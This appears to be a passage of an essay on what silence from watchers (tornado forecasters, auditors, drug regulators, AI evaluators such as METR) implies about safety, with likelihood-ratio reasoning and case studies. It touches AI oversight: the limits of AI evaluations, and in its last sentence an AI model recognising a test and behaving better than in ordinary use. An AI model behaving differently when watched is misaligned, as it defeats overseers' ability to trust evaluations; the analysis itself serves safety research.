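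The forecasters' threshold for warning also seems to have risen. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, detection fell and the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) among the signs that forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms, and so demanded more evidence before warning. Anyone who judged the forecasters' silence by their earlier reputation would have trusted it too much. Local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes also differed widely on all three official measures, for reasons the evaluation could not identify.

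The strongest tornadoes are a partial exception. Of the roughly 1,400 tornadoes in an average year, about 44 have a damage rating of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5. The service has met its target for advance notice of these since 2008. This may be because severe dangers are easier to see coming.

Auditors are a second example. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year must say so in a going-concern opinion. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, a 2013 review by Carson and colleagues, reports that 80% to 90% of American companies that received this warning did not fail in the following year. Yet 40% to 50% of the companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit. In Britain, the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield found in 2024 that auditors had given no warning for about three quarters of 250 listed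 companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022.

The likelihood ratio of silence is the share of dangers that the watcher misses divided by a number no greater than 1, so it can never be lower than that share. It is therefore at least 0.4 for the American auditors and at least 0.75 for the British ones. An investor who thinks a company with a clean opinion must be sound because auditors warn about everything is mistaken about how often auditors warn.

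Counting an auditor's mistakes is harder than counting a forecaster's. A forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado forms, but a going-concern opinion can frighten lenders and hasten the failure it warned about. A company's survival doesn't prove its auditor wrong either, because doubt about its survival may have been reasonable. Auditors' threshold for issuing these warnings has also shifted. Feldmann and Read, in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (2010), found that after Enron's collapse auditors became more likely to warn before a bankruptcy, then drifted back to their old level.

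### Advice against a known bias

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert carefully defended the popular intuition. He considered a decision-maker choosing between two options with the help of advisers who reduce complicated evidence to a simple recommendation. An adviser with a known bias is most informative when he recommends the option he is biased against, because the evidence for it must have been strong enough to overcome his bias. A recommendation that agrees with his bias is weak evidence, since he would have given it on almost any facts.

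When the skilled watcher in the table has a threshold of 0, for example, her alarm only doubles the odds of danger, while her silence divides them by 22. When her threshold is 2, her alarm multiplies the odds by 22, while her silence only halves them.

Calvert concluded that a decision-maker can do better by consulting an adviser who shares her leaning than by consulting a neutral one. She would follow her leaning anyway, so only advice that could change her mind is worth having, and an adviser who shares the leaning is most convincing when he advises against it. Applied to AI, this suggests that an alarmist's silence is most useful to a reader who is already inclined to reject a model as dangerous. A reader who already plans to use the model learns more from an enthusiast who warns against it.

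The result assumes that the adviser has seen real evidence, that the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias, and that he must recommend something and recommends whatever he would choose in her place. In Calvert's model, advice against the bias is stated outright, so the result applies fairly directly when an evaluator known for raising alarms publishes an all-clear. When the same evaluator publishes nothing, the result applies only if nothing else could explain the silence.

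Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that an adviser who fears seeming biased may withhold honest advice because a biased adviser would have said the same thing. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. An evaluator tired of being accused of raising false alarms has a similar motive to leave a borderline danger unreported and to publish an occasional all-clear. A widely known bias towards alarm can therefore make an evaluator's silence weaker evidence of safety, although it would make that silence stronger evidence if the evaluator were always candid.

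### Caution about harm and caution about claims

Evaluators who are cautious about harm have a low threshold for speaking out, because they would rather raise ten false alarms than miss a catastrophe. But people also call evaluators cautious when they won't assert anything in public without strong evidence, which raises the threshold. The same person can easily be cautious in both ways. For example, a toxicologist may refuse to take an untested drug and also refuse to tell a journalist that it is toxic.

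Conventional statistical standards make researchers cautious about claims. A researcher who reports an effect only if chance would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time has set her false alarm rate at 5%. If her d′ is 2, she detects 64% of real dangers, and the likelihood ratio of her silence is 0.38. That is more than eight times the ratio for an equally skilled watcher with a false alarm rate of 50%.

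In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen argued that researchers were playing down the danger that ice sheets would break up. A lawyer for car manufacturers had once challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued unchecked. Hansen could not name one on the spot, which puzzled him because the scientists he talked to seemed at least as worried as he was. An outsider who thought glaciologists habitually overreacted would have taken their public silence as reassurance, despite their private alarm. Hansen thought that caution earned scientists a reputation for authority, and that those who stressed dangers risked criticism and possibly the loss of funding.

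In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with later outcomes. They found that climate scientists, whom critics often accuse of alarmism, had underestimated several important changes and had overestimated others less often. They attribute this to professional norms such as restraint and dispassion, which lead scientists to demand more proof for dramatic findings than for dull ones, though these norms are only one possible cause. Because the evidence comes from selected cases, it shows the direction of the error better than its size. Still, the cases show that a field can have a public reputation for overreacting even when it more often underestimates.

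The UK's AI Security Institute tracks how quickly AI models are improving at cyber attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models released that spring substantially exceeded the faster trend. The institute underestimated the pace both times, which is not what one would expect from a body that overreacts. This doesn't prove that the institute is timid, because extrapolating from a trend that later accelerates is an honest mistake.

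### The alarms AI developers have raised

The companies have a longer record of public alarms than the evaluators do. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for deception, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the largest in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This case comes closest to a false alarm, though OpenAI had warned only of what might happen and had described the staged release as an experiment.

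By 2025 the precautions were more formal. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI applied biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. These decisions show a low threshold for acting, since doubt about safety was enough to trigger them. They show little about how well the companies can tell dangerous models from safe ones, because nobody released the same models without safeguards for comparison.

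The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is more instructive, because outsiders could check the warning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few large technology companies so they could secure their software first. Anthropic warned that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk. By 20 May, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), the early fears looked exaggerated, and some cybersecurity specialists thought the wider response was overblown.

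Three weeks later, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and split the warning into two claims, one of which concerned exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models had been looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

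The other claim, about finding flaws, was harder to settle. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found as much with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were not just hype, but left open how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

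The warning was therefore sound about exploitation but unproven about discovery, and the verdict in May that it had been exaggerated was hasty. By late June, Five Eyes intelligence partners were issuing their own warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such capabilities could be kept from malicious users.

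The absence of a disaster after April doesn't show that Anthropic overreacted. The companies with access were repairing software, and there would be no disaster whether the precaution worked or was never needed. So nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for AI developers the way they can for weather forecasters.

A company's threshold for issuing a warning may also differ from one kind of danger to another. A company that warns that its new model is alarmingly powerful is partly advertising it, a benefit it doesn't get from warning that its own safeguards have failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen what a model is asked and what it produces. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it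 led to a worse retrospective rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's readiness to warn about what its models could do was no help while it was unaware of the gap. Even when a company knows of such a lapse, its habit of warning about capabilities is poor evidence that it would disclose the lapse as quickly.

### Whether past false alarms discredit later ones

Critics often cite GPT-2 when a company or researcher raises a new alarm. The blogger Scott Alexander answered such criticism in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (December 2024). He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues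 that the warning "this will happen eventually, and it might happen now" is not refuted each time nothing happens. He applies this argument to people who mock AI safety researchers for worrying about each tenfold increase in training compute.

Some readers replied on Astral Codex Ten that harmless outcomes should still count for something. One gave the example of a person who is 99% sure that an event will occur and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. A quiet first day barely changes her confidence. After 990 quiet days, only one hundredth of the original 99% remains, about equal to the 1% she gave to the event never happening, so she should now think the chances are even. How fast her confidence should fall depends on when she expected the event, and there is no equivalent of an actuarial table for AI. Another reader pointed out that one person repeating a warning for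 years adds little evidence, but if the number of credible people giving it grows from one to ten, the danger may really be getting closer.

Alexander's argument rebuts the charge of fraud. GPT-2 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, so its harmlessness is only slight evidence about Mythos Preview. But the argument is less useful for drawing conclusions from silence. The doctor warns at every dose, so his sensitivity and his false alarm rate are both 100%. He is right to warn, but the patient can't learn from his warnings which dose will kill him. And because the doctor is never silent, there is no record of how reliable his silence would be. A watcher who objects to every new model because it is new and untested is in the same position. If she said nothing about one, a reader would need to know whether she had found a reason to think it safe or had just stopped looking.

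### Whether AI evaluators overreact

METR is the evaluator readers would most readily call alarmist, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how it behaves when the evidence is poor. In May 2026, METR judged Anthropic's evidence of low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, so even someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose it.

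Five respondents initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also warned that staff might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think this had happened.

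METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the safety conclusion. An evaluator prone to overreacting could have raised the alarm then. METR instead considered other evidence, including its own tests, and agreed. It graded several problems as significant but none as critical, the grade it reserved for faults serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion. METR was being cautious about accepting a claim of safety. It can criticize a company's reasoning severely without being alarmed about its model, so a reader who counts every criticism as an alarm will think METR's threshold for raising one is lower than it is.

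In November METR again paired a finding of low risk with a caveat, this time about Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had privileged access to company data when it reached this view, but it still acknowledged in its companion assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Other people were far more alarmed by the same findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz concluded that time was running out, and that if recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, did happen this quickly, everyone would probably die. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because METR was measuring the acceleration and judging the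 risk from particular models, while Mowshowitz was looking further ahead. But they suggest that METR's threshold for public alarm is higher than that of its most worried readers, so those readers' habits are a poor guide to what METR's silence means.

METR's discrimination is harder to judge than its threshold. Estimating d′ requires a reasonable number of cases where we later learned whether the danger was real, and for catastrophic AI risks there are almost none. The limited evidence suggests that discrimination is becoming more difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. When every strong model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from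 a dangerously better one.

If that trend reduced a skilled evaluator's d′ from 2 to 1 while she still raised false alarms in half of harmless cases, her sensitivity would fall from 98% to 84% and the likelihood ratio of her silence would rise from 0.05 to 0.32. Someone who judged her only by her false alarms could not tell that her silence had become much weaker evidence that a case was harmless.

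## What drug safety monitoring shows about missing alarms

Drug regulators, unlike AI evaluators, have a long record of cases where nobody raised an alarm and the drug later proved safe or harmful. A regulator usually approves a medicine after trials on a few thousand people, and then millions may take it. Pharmacovigilance monitors for harms that the trials missed. Much of it depends on people choosing to report what they see, so an absence of reports may mean that a drug is safe or that nobody reported the harm.

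### From a report to a warning

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can send a spontaneous report to the manufacturer or the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year, according to YubaNet, a Californian news site. Reports on drugs and vaccines went into separate databases until a single platform replaced them in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The FDA also plans to use the platform for whistleblower submissions.

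Nobody can read two million reports looking for patterns, so software does the first sorting. It typically checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Suppose a new drug has 1,000 reports, 20 of which mention liver failure, and liver failure appears in 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is then:

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.005 = 4

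A safety signal is a pattern in reports suggesting that a drug may cause a harm. In *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, González Mariño (2026) counted a pattern as a signal only if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) of at least 4.

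If doctors report only one in twenty reactions to a drug, whatever the reaction, the 20 and the 1,000 shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4. The unknown reporting rate cancels out, much as the chance of fossilisation did in Strevens's account of successful searches. But doctors report some reactions more readily than others. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several distortions: reports multiply once a harm becomes notorious, they tend to peak soon after a drug's launch, and a reaction's association with some drugs can mask the same reaction to another. An October 2026 editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, warns that these ratios reflect the reporting process as much as the drug.

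Clinical reviewers at the FDA then examine what the software has flagged, sometimes using other large databases. According to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*, the agency may change a drug's label, restrict its use, warn the public or, rarely, take it off the market. A 2007 law also requires the FDA to publish its potential signals every quarter. The list for April to June 2022 includes everolimus, a drug for cancer and transplant patients, because of a possible drug interaction. Almost eight months after the quarter ended, the agency was still considering whether to act, but an entry on the list counts as an alarm even before the agency decides.

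### What an empty file can mean

A regulator needs the number of people harmed and the number exposed to calculate a drug's risk, but spontaneous reports supply neither. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* notes that analysts mostly estimate exposure from sales, and that the count of harms may be too low because many go unreported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, estimated how many reactions go unreported. They collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. The median share of reactions missing from that system was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies that each followed a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, the median was still 85%.

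Newer estimates vary even more. Alatawi and Hansen (2017, *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*) compared the number of reports in the FDA's drug database with the number they expected. They based the expected number on how widely doctors prescribed each drug and how often it was known to cause each reaction. For statins, which lower cholesterol, reports made up between about 0.01% and 44% of the expected number, depending on the reaction. For biological drugs, the range was 0.002% to more than 100%, which shows that the expected numbers were rough.

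The comparison is firmer for the American vaccine reporting system, because the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the medical records of large health care organisations to estimate how many cases occurred. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, Miller and colleagues (2020) divided the rate of reports by this estimated rate of cases for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and Guillain–Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves). Their results appear below, with a Canadian figure from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* for toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin peels away.

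| Reaction | Product | Share of cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | Influenza vaccine | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 H1N1 pandemic influenza vaccine | 76% |
| Guillain–Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal influenza vaccine | 12% |
| Guillain–Barré syndrome | Human papillomavirus vaccine | 64% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | Any drug, Canada | 4% |

Anaphylaxis looks the same after either influenza vaccine, but doctors and patients reported it nearly six times as often after the pandemic one. Public attention is the most likely reason. The Canadian patients had one of the most dramatic drug reactions, yet the authorities received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases. So a harm can be severe and easy for a doctor to recognise and still go unreported.

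Reporting rates also differ between countries. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* counted reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Among countries that reported any cases, the rate ranged from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses. Eight of the 21 countries using the vaccine reported none. Some of these may have given too few doses to expect a case, but the twelvefold spread among the other countries suggests that a zero could also come from a monitoring system that missed cases.

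Doctors' reasons for not reporting correspond to several links in the chain from danger to public alarm. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) reviewed 65 papers. In 34% of them, doctors thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug had caused a particular reaction; in 45%, they feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion; and in 46%, they believed that regulators allow only well-tolerated drugs onto the market. Doctors who hold this last belief send no report because the regulator has approved the drug, and without reports the regulator sees no reason to reconsider.

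A regulator can miss most cases of a harm and still detect it, because raising an alarm doesn't take every case. Suppose doctors report 6% of cases, each independently of the others, and the software needs three reports to raise an alarm. If a drug has harmed 100 people, there is a 94% chance that at least three reports arrive. If it has harmed 20, the chance is 12%. The absence of an alarm is therefore some evidence that a drug doesn't cause a common and recognisable harm, even when nearly all cases go unreported. It is very little evidence against a rare harm, or one that doctors don't connect with the drug.

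### How much risk a clean record leaves open

If none of n patients has suffered a particular harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons who have never had a particular complication sometimes claim that their risk is zero.

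This "rule of three" follows from asking how high the true rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance that n patients in a row escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none is harmed, the drug could still harm as many as one patient in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million to the same standard requires three million people, far more than any ordinary drug trial enrols.

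The result is an upper limit, but it is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 3,000 cases without an event would be about one in 3,000, a third of the limit.

The rule also assumes that somebody checked all n patients. If only a share s of harms is reported, the upper limit on the true rate rises to 3/(s × n). With 3,000 patients and 6% reporting, having no reports is no stronger evidence of safety than finding no harm in 180 patients whom a doctor has examined, and the true rate could be as high as one in 60. If nobody knows s, the limit can't be calculated, and this is the most common situation in pharmacovigilance. A 2026 study, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting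 in Germany*, still lists the unknown extent of under-reporting as a major limitation of the data.

### Vioxx and the vaccine clots

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx on 24 May 1999. *Vioxx, FDA, and NEJM* (Berman, 2021) describes the former Olympic skater Dorothy Hamill praising it on the talk show *Larry King Live*. Merck had scripted her remarks, which left out the risk of fatal heart attacks. The company withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its launch.

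Spontaneous reports could do little to expose this risk, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs. Suppose that one in 100 of these patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug, and that the drug raises the risk by half. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would expect an average of 1.5 heart attacks a year instead of one. She could watch her patients closely and report every side effect she suspected, yet never connect the heart attacks to the drug.

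Only a comparison group could reveal the excess heart attacks. Merck had one in a large trial, published in 2000, that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. More patients had heart attacks on Vioxx, and Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. *Hollow Hunt for Harms* (Stegenga, 2016) reports that the researchers stopped counting cardiovascular events on 10 February 2000 but kept counting stomach and bowel events, where they expected Vioxx to do better, until 9 March. The journal's editors later concluded that the researchers had withheld data. The researchers replied that they had followed a plan fixed in advance and that adding later events would have been improper.

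The trial that ended sales of Vioxx was testing whether the drug prevented colorectal polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Of nearly 1,300 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on a placebo. The trial of 2,600 people revealed a risk that reports from millions of users had not.

In testimony to the Senate that November, David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 138,000 excess cases of serious heart disease, and compared this with two to four airliners crashing every week for five years (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*). The estimate drew on research that Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) published as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, which compared patients who had suffered serious heart disease with matched patients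 who had not. In Brumfiel (2005), *Painkiller blamed for heart-disease epidemic*, a second group of researchers said that many of the victims may not have needed the drug. Extrapolating to a whole country involves much guesswork, but about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, so even the lower figure means about one extra case for every 230 users.

The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Janssen caused a far rarer harm, and regulators found it far sooner. A few recipients developed blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors found the combination odd because a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding. Denmark paused the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021. On 7 April, about ten weeks after authorising the vaccine, the European regulator concluded that the clots were a possible side effect.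 It had reviewed 86 cases from a period in which around 25 million people had received the vaccine.

The FDA authorised the Janssen vaccine on 27 February 2021, twelve days before Denmark's pause. It recommended pausing the vaccine's use on 13 April, 45 days after authorisation, because of six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. By then, American doctors and regulators knew from the European findings what to look for. A later review of more than 17 million doses, summarised in CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Publications*, confirmed the risk.

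By these figures, the heart attacks were thousands of times as common per user as the clots, yet the drug's sale took more than forty times as long to stop. The clots were easier to find because almost nobody gets them otherwise. It also helped that governments were counting vaccine doses, symptoms began within about two weeks of a single injection, and the vaccines were under worldwide scrutiny. Merck held a disputed trial result that could have settled the matter earlier, while no company held one in the vaccine case. Two cases can't show how much each difference mattered.

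In 2003, the lack of an official warning about Vioxx was poor evidence that the drug was safe, because the monitoring system could barely detect the danger. By the summer of 2021, the lack of a warning about another reaction to the COVID-19 vaccines, as unusual and sudden as the one already found, would have been much better evidence that there wasn't one.

### What became of 603 possible signals

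The FDA publishes its potential safety signals, so outsiders can partly test whether it overreacts by checking how many it later acted on. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) tracked the 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them, taking action on 322 (78%) and closing the other 91 without action. Nearly all the actions included a change to the drug's label, and 59 of the signals led to a public communication such as a safety warning.

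If we count an alarm as real whenever the FDA acted on it, about 22% of resolved alarms were false. That rate would be much lower than the one for tornado warnings, about 70% of which prove false. But the agency was judging its own alarms, and adding a line to a label is an easy response to a doubtful signal. Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant published research on 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's decision for only 17 of them. They suggest that the agency either had evidence it didn't publish or should have investigated further. The missing corroboration is only weak evidence that the FDA's decisions were wrong, because 70% of the publications were reports of individual cases, which can rarely settle whether a drug causes a harm.

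The FDA lists a median of 48 signals a year, while thousands of drugs are on sale and each might cause many reactions. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless drug-and-reaction pairs that it lists, must therefore be close to zero. The likelihood ratio of its silence is then almost exactly the share of real harms that it fails to list. If it lists 90% of them, the ratio is about 0.1, and if it lists 30%, about 0.7. The outcomes of the 603 signals don't show which is closer to the truth, because the harms that the FDA missed never appeared on the list.

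### Stegenga's argument that medicine misses harms

Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, argues that the missed share is large, and that medical research underestimates harms at every stage. He begins with the first trials in humans, most of which are never published. Drugs that look safe go on to larger, more public trials, while drugs that look harmful tend to be dropped and their results left unpublished. A scientist assessing a new molecule therefore sees a sample that makes earlier ones look safer than they were, and she sets too low a prior probability that the new one is harmful.

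Researchers design later trials to detect benefits, and several of their methods make harms harder to detect. They often exclude old people, people with other diseases and people on other drugs, who are the most likely to be harmed. Some researchers also give everyone the drug for a while before the main trial and drop those who do badly on it. Trials are usually only large and long enough to show a benefit. For example, the attention deficit drug methylphenidate (Ritalin) can stunt children's growth, but this shows only after about three years.

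The way researchers measure a harm can also hide it. Many trials of antidepressants used a depression scale with a single question on suicide. A patient with passing suicidal thoughts could score 3 out of 4, develop severe, frequent ones on the drug, and still score 3. Researchers who used only that scale might then report that they had found no harm.

In a study that Stegenga cites, Tsang, Colley and Lynd took published trials that had reported no statistically significant serious harms and calculated the probability that each would have detected such a harm if it existed. These probabilities ranged from 7% to 37%. If a trial raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of its silence is between 0.98 (0.93 ÷ 0.95) and 0.66 (0.63 ÷ 0.95). Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of serious harm should lower that to somewhere between 19.7% and 14%, a much smaller change than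 "we found no significant harms" suggests.

His last stage is secrecy. When the cardiologist Steven Nissen searched for trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), he found 42, of which only seven had been published. He pooled the trials and found that the drug raised cardiovascular events by 43%. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, and the FDA had each reached similar conclusions but had not publicised them. In 1999 the diabetes researcher John Buse had warned about the drug in two talks. The company pressured him and his department head, and he gave in.

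Rosiglitazone can also be cited against Stegenga. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial and found no higher rate of heart attacks than on older diabetes drugs. Stegenga points out that GlaxoSmithKline funded the trial, that its patients had about 40% fewer heart attacks than similar people outside it, and that its main outcome included hospital admissions that probably had nothing to do with the drug. The example he relies on most therefore remains in dispute, and it shows how hard it can be to establish a moderate rise in a common illness, even after years of study by regulators and researchers.

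The philosopher and physician Jonathan Fuller raises a more general objection in *Medical Nihilism by Jacob Stegenga* (Fuller, 2020), a review of Stegenga's later book. The book argues that we should have little confidence that medical treatments work. Stegenga uses Bayes' theorem to make his argument but describes the probabilities only as "low" or "high". Fuller shows that the conclusion doesn't follow without numbers, and the available studies of medical research are too unrepresentative to provide them. He accepts that Stegenga has shown that we should be less confident than many of us are.

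Fuller was writing about benefits, but his objection also applies to harms. Stegenga makes a strong case that silence about a drug's harms is weaker evidence of safety than most patients suppose. How much weaker depends on the drug and the harm, and the estimates from 7% to 37% cover only one set of trials. Stegenga's list of withdrawn drugs is also limited because it includes only drugs whose harms were eventually found. It shows that early silence is often misleading, but it can't show how many drugs had no reported harms because they were safe.

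Staff at the British and European drug regulators defended secrecy on other grounds, telling the physician and writer Ben Goldacre that outsiders might misinterpret raw evidence of harms, as happened in the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The worry is fair, but they did not mention that the public has less reason to be reassured by an agency's silence when people know the agency withholds some bad news.

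### Counting the people who stayed well

Active surveillance involves much less guesswork. Researchers list everyone in a health system who received a drug, look up their later diagnoses, and compare the rate with the rate among similar people who didn't receive it. Because the data include patients who stayed well, researchers can report, for example, "no cases among 400,000 people" instead of just "no cases", and can apply the rule of three. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes the FDA's programmes of this kind, including the Sentinel System for drugs, which uses anonymised records.

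Researchers can also work out in advance how often such a system would miss a danger. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports 10,000 simulations of a vaccination campaign in which the vaccine caused harm. The simulated surveillance detected an increase in fever-related seizures almost every time, most often two months after vaccination began. It detected an increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome 90% of the time, most often after six months.

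If we assume a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a full campaign's silence about Guillain–Barré syndrome is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11. That would lower a prior of 20% to under 3%. Silence after only two or three months would be much weaker evidence, because even a real risk would usually not have triggered an alarm yet. These figures depend on the size of the risk and the surveillance system that the modellers assumed, and the system would miss a smaller risk more often. Because the assumptions are explicit, other researchers can change them and recalculate.

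Active surveillance has gaps too. It can detect a harm only if patients see a doctor who records it, so it will miss a two-pound weight gain even if millions of people are affected. Someone also has to investigate whether the drug causes that harm. Of the 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 that Dhodapkar and colleagues examined, only four had a relevant Sentinel assessment.

Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, argues that "there is no evidence of harm" supports "there is no harm" when relevant evidence has had time to come in and somebody has searched it exhaustively. In January 1994 Britain's Chief Medical Officer said there was no evidence that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, caused the human equivalent. The statement was true but was weak evidence of safety, because such diseases can take decades to appear. Two years later the government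 told Parliament that BSE had spread to people.

Cummings contrasts this with a 1987 study of scrapie, a related disease in sheep. The researchers had followed the human disease in France for 15 years and reviewed the world's literature without finding a case that came from sheep, and she thinks they were right to conclude that scrapie doesn't infect people. But their conclusion then became a basis for assessing the risk from BSE, which made the lack of evidence that BSE infected people seem more reassuring than it was. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a new AI model if they relied on its predecessor's clean record.

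### Which of these conditions AI monitoring meets

A lack of reported harms from a medicine is informative when researchers know how many people took it and roughly what share of harms would be reported, when enough time has passed, and when someone would connect the harm with the drug. AI companies could meet the first condition better than drug regulators do because they can count how often their models run, but outsiders usually can't. An evaluator knows how many tests it ran, but a modest number of tests proves little. By the rule of three, if a model behaves well in 3,000 test runs and then runs a million times a day, the test results are compatible with up to 1,000 bad runs every day.

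Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use. Trial patients are often healthier than the people who later take the drug, but being observed doesn't change how the drug affects their arteries. An AI model that recognises a test, however, might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

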